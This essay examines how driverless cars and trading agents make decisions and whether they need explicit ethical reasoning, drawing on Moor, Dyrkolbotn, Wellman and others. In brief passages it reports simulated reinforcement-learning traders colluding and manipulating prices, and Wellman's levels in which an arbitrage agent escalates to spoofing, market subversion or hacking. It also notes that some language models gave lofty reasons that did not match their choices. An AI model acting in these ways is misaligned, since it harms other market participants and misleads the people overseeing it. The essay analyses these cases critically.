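# Ethical decision-making in autonomous vehicles and high-frequency trading agents

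## How driverless cars and trading programs make decisions

In an autonomous vehicle, software does all the driving, at least under stated conditions, with no human watching the road. A trading agent is software that decides by itself which orders to send to a market. Both make choices that can harm strangers. A car that pulls out in front of a cyclist endangers the cyclist, and a program that fills a market with misleading orders costs other traders money. People who do these things are held accountable under traffic law, market rules and ordinary morality. The machines often act too quickly for anyone to review a choice beforehand, so protections for other people must already be built into the software or the controls around it.

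Researchers disagree about what form that protection should take. Some think it is enough for designers to set safety limits, such as a minimum distance to pedestrians or a maximum sum at risk. Others think the machine needs explicit ethical reasoning, meaning that it evaluates its own options against represented norms or values. Judging between these views requires some knowledge of what the machines currently compute. Most of that computation consists of listing the options, giving each a score, and choosing the one with the best score.

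### One decision of a car

A driverless car following a cyclist on a two-lane street takes continuous readings from its cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Its software merges these readings into a list of nearby objects, with an estimated position, speed and type for each. All of these estimates carry some error.

Because the cyclist may ride straight on or swerve around a pothole, the software next predicts a range of likely positions for each coming moment. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, describe a planner that uses bell curves to give every road user a most likely position and a margin of uncertainty around it.

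The software then plans trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point, usually covering the next few seconds. Some planners generate hundreds of candidates and compare them. Others, including the one that Tolksdorf and colleagues built, run an optimisation routine that searches directly for the trajectory with the best score. The score comes from a cost function, the formula a planner uses to rate its options, and lower scores are better. The car follows the first fraction of a second of the chosen trajectory, takes in new sensor data and plans again, typically about ten times a second. It can therefore drop a plan to overtake in the next cycle if a van comes round the bend.

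The designers' priorities sit in the cost function. A simple one has three terms:

cost = (a × collision risk) + (b × rule violation) + (c × delay)

Collision risk here means the chance of a crash multiplied by how bad the crash would be. Rule violation is 1 if the path breaks a traffic rule and 0 if it doesn't, and delay is in seconds. The designers choose the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose the street has a solid centre line that cars may not cross, and that local law sets no minimum distance for passing a bicycle. The car has three options, with numbers invented to keep the arithmetic easy:

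| Option | Collision risk | Who bears most of it | Rule violation | Delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind the cyclist | 1 | The car's passengers, from traffic behind | 0 | 10 |
| Pass close, inside the line | 4 | The cyclist | 0 | 0 |
| Pass wide, across the line | 2 | Oncoming drivers and the car's passengers | 1 | 0 |

With weights of 1 for collision risk, 3 for rules and 0.5 for delay, staying behind the cyclist has a penalty of 6, the close pass 4 and the wide pass 5, so the car makes the close pass. Lowering the weight on rules from 3 to 1 reduces the penalty for the wide pass to 3. The car then chooses it, and most of the danger moves from the cyclist to the oncoming drivers and the car's own passengers. Tripling the weight on collision risk instead, with the rule weight still at 3, changes the penalties to 8, 12 and 9, so the car stays behind the cyclist.

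The street, the sensor readings and the predictions were the same each time. An engineer who set the rule weight high may have been thinking only of legality, and may never have noticed that this put the cyclist at greater risk.

The collision term also depends on whose risk it counts. Tolksdorf and colleagues tested this choice in 683 simulated traffic scenarios, using a planner that trades risk against travel efficiency. One version counted only the risk to its own car, and another averaged that with the risk from other road users' points of view. At a T-junction, the first version turned left before another vehicle arrived, while the second stopped and let the vehicle pass. Across the scenarios, counting everyone's risk raised the car's own risk score by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and lowered the score of each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. These scores are the planner's own estimates,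 not crash counts, and the other simulated vehicles never reacted to the car. Still, the experiment supports the arithmetic above with a working planner, because changing one term of the formula shifted danger from one set of people to another.

### One decision of a trading agent

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, which lists the unfilled buy and sell orders at each price. The small order book below, for a share worth about $10, has the same depth as the one in *TradeGauntlet*, a market simulator that Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) built to test controls on trading agents.

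| Buy orders (lots) | Price | Sell orders (lots) |
|---|---|---|
| | $10.03 | 10 |
| | $10.02 | 10 |
| | $10.01 | 10 |
| 10 | $9.99 | |
| 10 | $9.98 | |
| 10 | $9.97 | |

A lot is the standard unit of quantity, 100 shares for most US stocks. A bid is an order to buy at a stated price or lower, and an offer (or ask) is an order to sell at a stated price or higher. The best bid here is $9.99, the best offer is $10.01, and the two-cent gap between them is the spread. A buyer who wants 15 lots immediately gets 10 at $10.01 and the other 5 at $10.02. Until someone posts a lower offer, the next buyer also pays $10.02.

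A market maker is a trader who keeps a bid and an offer in the order book at the same time, hoping to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher. One lot bought at $9.99 and sold at $10.01 earns $2. The danger is that the price falls between the purchase and the sale. A market maker who is slow to cancel a bid when bad news arrives will buy from people who have already heard it. Latency, the delay between an event in the market and the arrival of a trader's response, therefore matters a great deal. Wellman (2016), in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, lists what firms pay for to reduce it: specialised hardware, dedicated communication lines, direct data feeds, and space for their computers next to the exchange's.

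Suppose a trading agent is a market maker in this book. It first reads the orders at each price, its own unfilled orders and the number of shares it holds. Then it forecasts the price movement, often using the imbalance between the two sides, which is buy orders minus sell orders, divided by the total. If the buy side grows to 50 lots while the sell side stays at 30, the imbalance is 20/80, or 0.25, and the price is somewhat more likely to rise than to fall.

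The size of the effect depends on the stock. Nandi and colleagues measured it for five Nasdaq shares over a single day in June 2012. For Microsoft, an imbalance of 0.25 was followed by an average rise of about 0.12 half-spreads over the next second, which would be roughly an eighth of a cent in the order book above. For Apple, Amazon and Google, the signal was nearly useless.

Finally, the agent chooses an action, such as canceling its offer at $10.01 and placing a new one at $10.02, or doing nothing. An advantage of an eighth of a cent per share is trivial on one order, but a program can collect it thousands of times a day. Other traders forecast from the same order book, so an order can also move the price without being filled. Spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they are filled, relies on this effect.

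### Programmed and learned strategies

An engineer can write the agent's strategy by hand, such as a rule that raises both prices by one cent if the imbalance exceeds 0.2, or have the program learn a strategy.

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The program develops its strategy over many thousands of trials, without a programmer writing it. For a market maker, the reward might be the profit from each simulated day, minus a penalty for ending the day with too many shares. At first the program places orders more or less at random. After each batch of trials, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make actions that led to more reward more likely in similar situations, and other actions less likely. Because a cheap purchase in the morning can turn into a loss by the afternoon, many methods also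 estimate how much reward is still to come from a given situation. The program must also keep trying actions that look unpromising, or it would settle on the first passable strategy it found.

Anyone can read the handwritten rule and ask why the threshold is 0.2. A learned strategy consists of thousands or millions of numbers, and engineers find out what it does mainly by running it. If the designers forget something, a programmed trader still makes only the moves its code provides for, although several such moves can combine badly. A learning program may find any move that its controls permit and its reward favours, including one that would have appalled the designers had they thought of it. Wellman notes that, in both cases, traders apply their models to circumstances that nobody anticipated.

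Developers of driverless cars commonly train the prediction step on recorded traffic, and some now train a neural network to do most or all of the planning as well. In that case, there may be no written list of weights to inspect.

Some newer trading agents run on language models, the programs behind chatbots, and take their task in plain words. Nandi and colleagues tested two models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Every 60 seconds during a 12-minute session, the model received the order book, its open orders, its completed trades and the reasons for any rejected orders, then returned its next orders as structured text. If the simulator could not parse a reply, it treated the reply as a decision to do nothing.

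### How fast the decisions come

A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, but a driver surprised by a hazard usually needs a second or more to get a foot to the brake. In that second, a driverless car goes through its planning cycle about ten times, although the manoeuvre it plans may take several seconds to carry out.

High-frequency trading is automated trading in which programs place and cancel orders within milliseconds or less and speed is itself an advantage. Wellman gives the example of a New York trader who splits one order among several exchanges. When the first piece reaches an exchange in Weehawken, New Jersey, high-frequency traders see it and race to the exchanges in Mahwah and Carteret. The race takes around 200 microseconds, and a person needs more than a thousand times as long to press a button. Wellman also reproduces a UK regulator's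 record of one trader's activity over 609 milliseconds, too fast for a human supervisor to follow, in which eight orders entered the book, six were cancelled and two ended in trades.

Some trading agents are slower. The language models in *TradeGauntlet* made one decision each minute, which is slow enough for a person to check an order before it goes out. Whoever sets up the agent decides whether to include that check.

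### Deployment in late 2026

Driverless taxis are an ordinary commercial service in parts of the United States and China. The largest US operator is Waymo, owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Waymo served 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and by October its cars had driven more than 300 million miles autonomously (Fraga, 2026, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*). In California alone, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, about 357,000 a week, according to an analysis of state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

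Hubbard also found that the cars carry no passenger for nearly half their miles, so everyone they could injure on those miles is outside the car. Europe is further behind. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found in October that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe, though several companies were testing cars in London.

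Automation is much older in finance. Wellman said in 2016 that algorithms already accounted for a major share of market activity by any measure. Access to trading agents widened in May 2026, when the US broker Robinhood (2026) began letting customers connect their own AI agents to a separate account, at first for shares only. The agents can look up prices and simulate, place and cancel orders, and they can trade without confirmation if the customer has told them to. Robinhood states that it does not supervise, monitor or audit them.

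By 29 September, more than 150,000 Robinhood customers had opened accounts for agents. That day Robinhood (2026) announced a trading agent built into its app, then "coming soon", for customers who have no agent of their own. The customer approves each trade unless they turn that setting off. Once they do, Robinhood's agent agreement says an automated strategy can keep trading until the customer pauses or deletes it, and pausing it does not cancel orders already sent.

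## What counts as explicit ethical reasoning

The cost function in the cyclist example included a term for harm. People might disagree about whether that is a simple kind of ethical reasoning or just arithmetic with a safety setting. Much of the writing on this question starts from a classification by the philosopher James Moor.

### Moor's four kinds of machine

Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorts machines by how ethics enters into what they do. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions do people good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Examples include a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments, and the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks the customer's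 balance and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Ordinary human adults are the standard example.

Cars and trading agents are all ethical-impact agents because they affect people. We can decide how a car should treat a cyclist without settling whether a machine could be conscious. The remaining distinction is between implicit and explicit agents, which Moor describes as the difference between acting according to ethics and acting from ethics. A cash machine that pays out the right sum acts according to the rule against theft, but nothing in it represents theft. However, Moor (2007) wrote in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot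 Ethics* that an explicit agent might only act as if it had general principles, and that its difference from an implicit one may sometimes be a matter of degree. These qualifications give an engineer little help in working out which kind of machine she has built.

### Machines that cannot break a rule

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, draw a sharper line between the two kinds of agent. By "ethical" they mean living up to the concrete expectations people have of a machine, whatever moral theory lies behind those expectations. An implicit agent meets an expectation because it is unable to violate it, typically because its designers have removed the bad options from its choices. An explicit agent evaluates whether each option is permitted or forbidden, and it may break a rule if that serves the rule's purpose better.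 Their example is a driverless car that breaks a traffic rule to greatly reduce the risk of a serious accident.

Their formal definition compares three groups of options open to a machine at a given moment: those the machine treats as permitted, those that people's expectations really permit, and those that would prove the machine defective. The options an implicit agent treats as permitted really are permitted and are ethically equal, and every other option would prove a defect. An explicit agent sorts its options along the same lines as the expectations do. If it treats one option as permitted, it treats every ethically equal option the same way, and it never puts a permitted option in the same class as a forbidden one. It also has at least one option that would be wrong without proving a defect. An implicit agent has no such option, so no machine can fit both definitions at the same moment.

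Dyrkolbotn and colleagues illustrate the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents with a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down the stairs. If the cleaner is an implicit agent, such an accident means that it malfunctioned. If it is an explicit agent, engineers have a good theory of how it chooses. The theory predicts that the cleaner will avoid pushing toddlers, but the engineers cannot guarantee this, so an accident would be a bad choice rather than a malfunction.

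Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class a machine's ethical reasoning as explicit only if engineers cannot prove that the machine will always pick an ethical option. Otherwise they class it as implicit, because they take autonomy to involve some unpredictability. This suits their interest in legal liability, but unpredictability is an odd requirement for a car. A machine can evaluate its options against norms and still be predictable, much as an accountant who applies the tax rules correctly is predictable.

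### A test in four parts

Without the unpredictability requirement, the two accounts yield four conditions. A machine reasons explicitly about ethics if:

1. it stores norms separately from its goal;
2. it judges its options against those norms;
3. it has a stated method for resolving conflicts between norms;
4. it can give a reason for its choice, and the reason matches how it actually chose.

Storing norms separately matters because almost any program maximises something. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues point out that a calculator could be said to maximise the utility of correct arithmetic, with large effects on the world, yet nobody credits it with ethics. The program also has to use the norms it stores, since a code of conduct in a file it never reads doesn't affect its decisions. Both accounts mention conflicts between norms.

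The demand for a reason is more contentious. Moor thinks that asking a robot to justify its decisions is the most credible way to judge its competence, because people often disagree about the right answer. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues reply that several ethical theories can recommend the same action, and that a machine good enough at rationalising could produce a plausible reason for almost anything. That objection is sound, but only against reasons composed after the decision, and a reason taken from the record of the decision itself is much better evidence.

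### Hard cases

A speed limiter meets none of the criteria for explicit ethical reasoning. It prevents the car from exceeding a set speed, even to avoid a skidding lorry.

The weighted cost function is harder to classify. An engineer can print the breakdown of any score, which provides a reason of sorts, and the weights settle every conflict. But the formula adds harm to delay, so it combines norm and goal in one number and can rank an option as worse but never mark it as wrong. The danger the car may impose on other people therefore depends on how much weight its designers give to delay. In the cyclist example, if they had set that weight at 0.2 instead of 0.5, staying behind would have scored 3, lower than the close pass, and the cyclist would have been safer.

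Dyrkolbotn and colleagues class machines of this type as implicit, even when the machine calculates the numbers itself. By contrast, the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer et al., 2020) lists nine ethical machines as consequentialist, meaning they rate actions by their outcomes. A total that measures only well-being could serve as a norm, but including punctuality in the same total makes that problematic. Planners that spread risk among road users by a stated principle of fairness fall somewhere in between.

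Strictly ranked rules cause the most disagreement. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe an uncrewed aircraft for which harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging itself and damaging property. To choose between two plans, the program ignores the violations they share and compares the worst remaining violation in each. It rejects the plan with the worse violation or, if the two are equally bad, the plan with more violations. Dennis gives an example at an airport in *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*. The aircraft can turn left and damage itself and airport equipment, turn right and damage itself and perhaps hit people, or continue and risk colliding with a crewed aircraft. Both turns damage the aircraft, so the program ignores that damage and ranks the risk to people on the right as worse than the damage to equipment on the left.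 Continuing also endangers people, so the aircraft turns left.

This design passes all four parts of the test, and Dennis and Fisher consider it explicit. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues list it in a footnote as implicit, although one of them, Slavkovik, co-wrote the original paper about it with Dennis and Fisher. The footnote gives no argument, but the design's predictability would be enough to disqualify it under the stricter definition. Dennis and Fisher demonstrated that predictability when they used model checking, a technique that checks every possible run of a program, to confirm that the aircraft picks the least unethical plan available. Moor would probably side with Dennis and Fisher, since he counts Isaac Asimov's fictional robots as explicit agents, and Asimov's three laws of robotics are a strict ranking too.

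A program that vetoes forbidden actions stores its prohibitions separately, checks each proposed action against them and can report which rule it applied. In markets this could be a pre-trade gate, a check outside the trading agent that can reject an order before it reaches the market. Such a program usually has no way to handle conflicts between rules. Suppose a car must not cross a solid line and must not stop in a tunnel, and a broken-down lorry blocks its lane. The veto rules out both options, leaving the car with no permitted action. A program with only a veto is therefore an implicit agent. Adding a ranking for cases in which every option breaks a rule would make it something like the aircraft.

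The last case is a language model told to respect a conduct code. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), a test of the values of AI agents, includes a written code for GPT-5.4 that ranks preventing harm first and legitimate authority second, and lets loyalty outweigh fairness. This code supplies both norms and a method for resolving conflicts between them, whereas a prompt that merely reminds a trading agent of market rules supplies only norms. Including the code does not guarantee that it controls the model's choice.

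In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six classic moral dilemmas from 13 language models. Other language models graded the reasoning on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale, which runs from fear of punishment at stage 1 to universal principles at stage 6. About 86 percent of the answers were graded at the top two stages, which only about a fifth of people reach. Most models' choices broadly fit their reasons, but a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave high-minded reasons for choices more typical of stages 3 and 4. The finding is suggestive but not decisive, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people can make the same choice for good or bad reasons. A more direct check would be to reverse two values in the code and see whether the model's choices also reverse. Most existing tests cannot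 help because, as *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) points out, they score only a model's verdict, not its chain of reasoning.

### Other disputes about the boundary

Some researchers classify machines by where their ethics came from. *Immune Moral Models?* (2021) treats all machines with hand-written ethics as implicit, because their designers guarantee how they behave, and all those that learn their ethics as explicit. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) also counts an agent that learns from experience as explicit, but concedes that Moor would probably disagree. An awkward consequence is that a neural network trained to brake for pedestrians would be an explicit ethical reasoner, even though no one could point to a norm inside it, while the aircraft with its ranked principles would not. Moor accepts hand programming, neural networks and simulated evolution as possible routes to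 an explicit agent.

Another objection is that existing machines are not ethical, only "safety plus". Winfield, Michael and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Ethics*, answer with the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole. They argue that the act keeps the child safe but is also moral because of the intention behind it, and that an ethical robot carries out the good intentions of its designers. By that reasoning, a speed limiter would also be ethical, since its designers have good intentions too. Their weaker claim, that such robots can take one kind of moral consideration into account, is more convincing.

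By any of these standards, few machines in commercial use qualify. In *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, Czyszczoń (2025) classes most current AI, including driverless cars, as implicit agents and describes explicit agents as still largely a research programme.

### Writing norms in, learning them, or both

In a top-down design, people write the norms into the program, while in a learned (or bottom-up) design, the program extracts them from examples or feedback. A hybrid design combines the two methods.

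Tolmeijer and colleagues note that top-down designs are predictable and use knowledge people already have, but that meaning can get lost when someone turns a general norm into exact code. Dennis and Fisher ran into this problem with a smart home program that followed the doctrine of double effect, an old principle from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The programmers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. Then they simulated a fire at night, when people needed the lights on to see their way out. Turning on the lights was therefore a bad effect serving as the means to a good one, so the program, applying the principle exactly as written, ruled it out and did not evacuate the house. One possible fix is to treat the electricity use as a side effect of the lights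 rather than part of the means to safety. Dennis and Fisher conclude that it is not enough for the people affected to approve a list of values, and that engineers also have to test the system on particular scenarios.

With learned designs, people don't have to write everything down. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Delphi, a system that learned from 1.7 million annotations of everyday moral situations. But a program may learn the wrong rule, or fail on cases unlike its training data. According to *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025), critics also complain that such models offer no transparent justification for their judgements. They tend to fail the parts of the four-part test that concern conflicts and reasons.

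*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) combines explicit moral rules with reinforcement learning. A simulated robot has to carry a package across a narrow bridge, where it may knock people into the river and where people sometimes fall in by themselves. At first it ignores a drowning person and continues the delivery. After feedback from a "moral judge" that a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, the robot adds a rule to that effect. Feedback can also teach it which of two rules takes priority when it cannot obey both. Reinforcement learning handles the practical side, such as finding a route to the person in the water. The robot therefore learns norms that a person can read. The judge in the experiments was itself a rule-based program, so they show that the robot can learn from perfectly consistent feedback,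 but human judges would contradict themselves and each other.

Adding morality to a learning program's reward would be simpler, but it brings back the problem with the cost function. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that some methods cannot guarantee that a program will follow its moral principles when violating them earns a much larger reward.

### An asset manager with moral values

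Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Multi-Agent Based Ethical Asset Management* (2016), describe a top-down trading agent that meets all four conditions. It has a belief-desire-intention architecture, which keeps apart what the program stores as true (beliefs), what it aims for (desires) and what it settles on doing (intentions). Cointe and colleagues added three kinds of ethical knowledge:

- Value supports link an action in a given situation to a value, for or against. Buying a share when its volatility is above a set limit, for instance, counts against carefulness.
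- Moral rules attach a label such as "moral" or "immoral" to an action or a value. One rule makes it moral to act in line with the value "environment".
- Ethical principles combine those labels with what the agent wants and is able to do.

In the experiment, the agent had three principles, all of which excluded immoral trades. It preferred trades that were possible, desirable and moral. If there were none, it accepted possible and desirable trades with no moral label. If there were none of those either, it accepted possible and moral trades that it had no reason to want or avoid.

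Suppose the agent has cash, and for each of three shares the average price over the last 20 minutes rises above the average over the last 40. Its trading rule normally treats this as a signal to buy. Two of the shares are EDF, a French electricity producer, and Legrand, a French maker of electrical equipment.

| Share | What the agent has stored | Moral label | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDF | Produces nuclear energy | Moral and immoral | Never trade |
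| Legrand | Has an FSC label, a forestry certificate | Moral | Buy |
| A third company | Nothing relevant | None | Buy only if no desirable moral trade is available |

EDF gets two labels because its nuclear plants support one environmental value, fighting climate change, and go against another, promoting renewable energy. The agent does not weigh these values against each other, and a single "immoral" label rules out the trade. This is a blunt way to resolve a conflict, but it is stated explicitly, and the stored rules also contain the reason for the refusal. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would presumably still call this agent implicit, since it cannot make a trade that its rules label immoral.

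Cointe and colleagues then ran a simulated market. For each share, ten agents placed random orders to provide noise. Eight more agents followed the trading rule without any ethics, and two used the full ethical reasoning process. All of them started with assets worth about €500. Cointe and colleagues show the portfolio of one ethical agent, which they describe as representative. Its number of EDF shares never changed, and it traded Legrand shares the most. It bought and sold other shares when no moral trade was available.

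The agent followed its rules, but the rules have a gap because they apply to trades and not to what the agent already owns. Its rule against trading in nuclear energy made selling EDF as immoral as buying it, so the agent kept its EDF shares to the end. A human investor with the same values would probably have sold them on the first day.

Cointe and colleagues mention that an agent's moral rules could cover spoofing, but the rules in their example are about which companies to trade, not how to behave in the market. They also set aside the speed of trading, and their agents received new price statistics only once a minute. Cointe and colleagues did not measure how much profit, if any, the ethical agents gave up.

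## The argument that these machines must reason about ethics themselves

Cointe and colleagues showed that engineers can give a trading program moral rules and have it obey them. It doesn't follow that driverless cars or trading agents need such rules. The case that they do goes roughly like this:

1. The machine's choices affect people who did not agree to the risk.
2. No human can review each choice in time.
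3. Situations vary too much for designers to settle them all in advance.
4. The norms that apply conflict with each other or call for judgement.
5. Therefore, the machine must evaluate its options ethically.

Writers tend to defend one or two of these premises and assume the others. Even together, the four premises do not quite establish the conclusion. Someone could accept them all and still decide to keep such machines off the road and out of the market, or to have engineers do the ethical reasoning beforehand. The conclusion follows only if a machine that reasons about ethics would protect people better than those alternatives, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would.

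### Kuipers on cooperation and trust

One version of the argument starts from the purpose of ethics. Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, describes ethics as a set of beliefs that a society passes on to its members to encourage positive-sum interactions, in which people gain more in total than they lose, and discourage negative-sum ones. A voluntary sale is positive-sum because each side values what it gets more than what it gives up, while theft is negative-sum because the victim typically loses more than the thief gains.

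Cooperation exposes people to exploitation, so it requires trust, and people can trust strangers only if nearly everyone keeps certain norms. Kuipers's example is the painted stripe down the middle of a road. The stripe can't stop a car, but drivers rely on it to separate them from oncoming traffic, and in return they stay on their own side even when it is congested. Kuipers argues that driverless cars and high-speed trading systems make their own decisions and could therefore count as members of society, so people should be able to expect ethical behaviour from them too. If drivers couldn't rely on driverless cars to respect the stripe, they would have to treat every one as a threat.

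Kuipers then looks for norms that would make a driverless car trustworthy. He rejects "never harm a human being" because no car could guarantee it. He proposes instead that a robot should never harm a human deliberately, should be no more likely than a skilled and alert human to cause harm by accident, and must learn to anticipate and avoid "Deadly Dilemmas", in which it will hit one of two groups of people whatever it does.

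Kuipers thinks the ethical knowledge a car most needs is how to avoid dilemmas. A driver who has had a fright in a narrow street learns to enter the next one slowly enough to leave room for an emergency stop. If an apparent dilemma arises anyway, he wants the car to brake immediately and steer to minimise the risk of injury. The car's sensors cannot establish that exactly two outcomes are possible, and a near miss is far more likely than a true dilemma.

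Kuipers gives a good account of why machines have to follow norms. It is less convincing as an argument for explicit ethical reasoning, because a car with a low speed limit for narrow streets and a reliable emergency brake would do much of what he asks without judging anything right or wrong. Engineers could even do the learning outside the car, by studying near misses across a whole fleet and changing the software. Kuipers asks only for principles that a machine can learn or that engineers can program. He mentions trading systems, but the norms he drafts are for cars and internet companies.

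### Wellman and Rajan on wider initiative

The financial version of the argument is about arbitrage, which means profiting from a difference in an asset's price between two markets. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Michael Wellman*, gives the example of a share that trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another. A program that buys in the first and immediately sells in the second makes $2. Wellman points out that in practice there are transaction costs, a price may move before the program completes both trades, and it isn't always clear what counts as the same asset.

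Wellman sorts the possible behaviour of an arbitrage program into four levels, from least to most aggressive:

1. It passively searches for price gaps that already exist.
2. It amplifies gaps by moving the market on purpose, for instance by spoofing.
3. It tries to create new gaps, for instance by introducing new financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting the market.
4. It maliciously subverts the market.

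Kumar reports Wellman's concern that agents might hack accounts to report false events that move prices, which would presumably belong at the top level.

The program's goal at all four levels is to profit from price gaps, and only its range of actions grows. A more competent program could therefore move up a level without anyone changing its instructions. There is already some evidence for this. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that reinforcement-learning programs in a simulated market found ways to collude and even to manipulate prices.

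Wellman and Uday Rajan argue that, as agents take more initiative, society needs clearer ethical and legal boundaries, along with norms and the means to enforce them. Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge, who introduce the paper in *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, observe that regulators already struggle to tell legitimate innovation from market manipulation when the traders are human. They add that Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system for granted, but that large numbers of fast machines may strain it enough to call its basic values into question.

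Wellman and Rajan's conclusion is weaker than step 5, because regulators could draw the boundaries and exchanges could police them without any agent evaluating its own orders. But Wellman told Kumar that government agencies are "really outgunned" in technology. If outside enforcement cannot keep up, some of the restraint has to come from the trading firms and their programs.

Firms can block some of the levels more easily than others. A program needs access to issue a new instrument or break into an account, and its owner can usually withhold that access. Spoofing only requires placing and canceling orders, which an honest market maker does all day. A simple limit on the agent's actions is therefore least useful at the second level, where the same cancellation may be innocent or deceptive depending on the reason for it.

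### People who did not agree to the risk

A passenger chooses to ride in a driverless taxi, but the cyclist in front of it has made no such choice and has no say in how much weight the taxi's planning software gives to delay. Traders accept that they may lose money, but they don't agree to be deceived. A financial crisis can also cost people their jobs even if they have never placed an order.

However, many ordinary machines can hurt people who never agreed to the risk. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) notes that engineers have always dealt with this by adding safety features or limiting where people use the machine. Lift doors have sensors that stop them closing on people, and lawn mowers have guards over their blades. If every machine that could cause harm needed moral reasoning, kettles and fridges would need it too.

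Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in such a situation, and its trainers make sure it is safe, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, deals with matters of life and death, but it only advises the operator, who makes the decision.

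In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to be safe, but deny that this is true of every machine. An operator can take on the moral role for Corti, whereas a driverless car has no operator. That is a fair reply to the example, but the car's designers could still take on the role before the journey begins. Because the cyclist has not consented, somebody has to protect them, but that does not settle who should do it.

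### Choices that no one can review in time

Formosa and Ryan's main example is emergency braking, where the car has to act before it could consult a human. High-frequency trading is an even clearer case, since an agent may make hundreds of decisions before a supervisor has read one. But some trading agents are slow enough for a person to approve each order, and customers who turn that approval off do so for convenience. Formosa and Ryan would allow a machine to make the moral judgement when asking a human is "too inefficient", which is a much weaker condition than impossibility.

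The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy would rather keep moral decisions with people. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* (2013), he argues that we don't need machines that debate right and wrong, and should instead make them "inherently safe and law abiding". He explained this approach in *Roman Yampolskiy on AI Safety Engineering*, an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He said safety engineers treat an AI system as a product and care about whether it strictly follows its formal specifications. His example is a military drone that finds possible targets by itself but needs a human to decide whether to fire.

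The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, objected that safety engineering may be enough for limited systems but not for fully autonomous machines with general intelligence. Yampolskiy conceded the point. He thinks fully autonomous machines can never be safe and that nobody should build them, though he doubts he will persuade the world.

Driverless cars don't fit neatly into this scheme. They don't have general intelligence, so product safety seems the right approach, but unlike the drone, they have no human to make the final decision. Even if the car is a product that has to meet a specification, somebody must still write down how close it may pass a cyclist when the alternative is to endanger someone else.

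Formosa and Ryan see speed as a reason to let the car decide. They imagine a choice between swerving into a tree, killing the person in the car, and continuing forward, killing a child. A human driver would act on instinct, while a car could have time to take moral considerations into account. Yet the car can only compare considerations that engineers or training data have already supplied. If good moral decisions take time, the engineers have far more of it than the car, since they can think for months and run the planner through thousands of simulated crashes before it goes on the road. People don't have time to supervise each choice, but they can still supervise how the machine makes them.

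### Situations that nobody foresaw

Designers' advance planning helps less in situations they did not imagine, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light or a mattress falling off a van on a motorway. In markets, other traders adapt, so a strategy that did no harm last month may do some this month. An oversight also does more harm when it is repeated widely. Wellman notes that a firm can copy the same trading method across securities and exchanges worldwide, which also copies any mistakes in it.

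Van Wynsberghe and Robbins answer that people can restrict where an unpredictable machine operates. The engineers behind AlphaGo cannot predict its next move, but nobody is in danger because the program only plays the board game Go. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher is safe partly because it works inside a box, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes might hit someone. According to Formosa and Ryan, the equivalent for driverless cars would be special zones that exclude human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and have signs and markings the cars can read in any weather.

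Formosa and Ryan object that such zones could make people less safe overall, since everyone outside them would still have to rely on more dangerous human drivers. Even inside the zones, a car could break down in front of another, or an animal could get in. The first objection is strong, but only if driverless cars are safer than people. An operator can also restrict its cars to certain streets, speeds and weather without banning everyone else, a compromise that neither side discusses at length. This makes surprises rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

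Restrictions have much smaller drawbacks in markets, and neither they nor changes to how trading works require the agent to tell right from wrong. A firm can confine its agent to a few shares and small orders, and add a pre-trade gate to reject anything outside those limits. Exchanges could also match orders once a second and hide them until then, as Wellman has suggested, so that being a few microseconds faster would no longer be an advantage.

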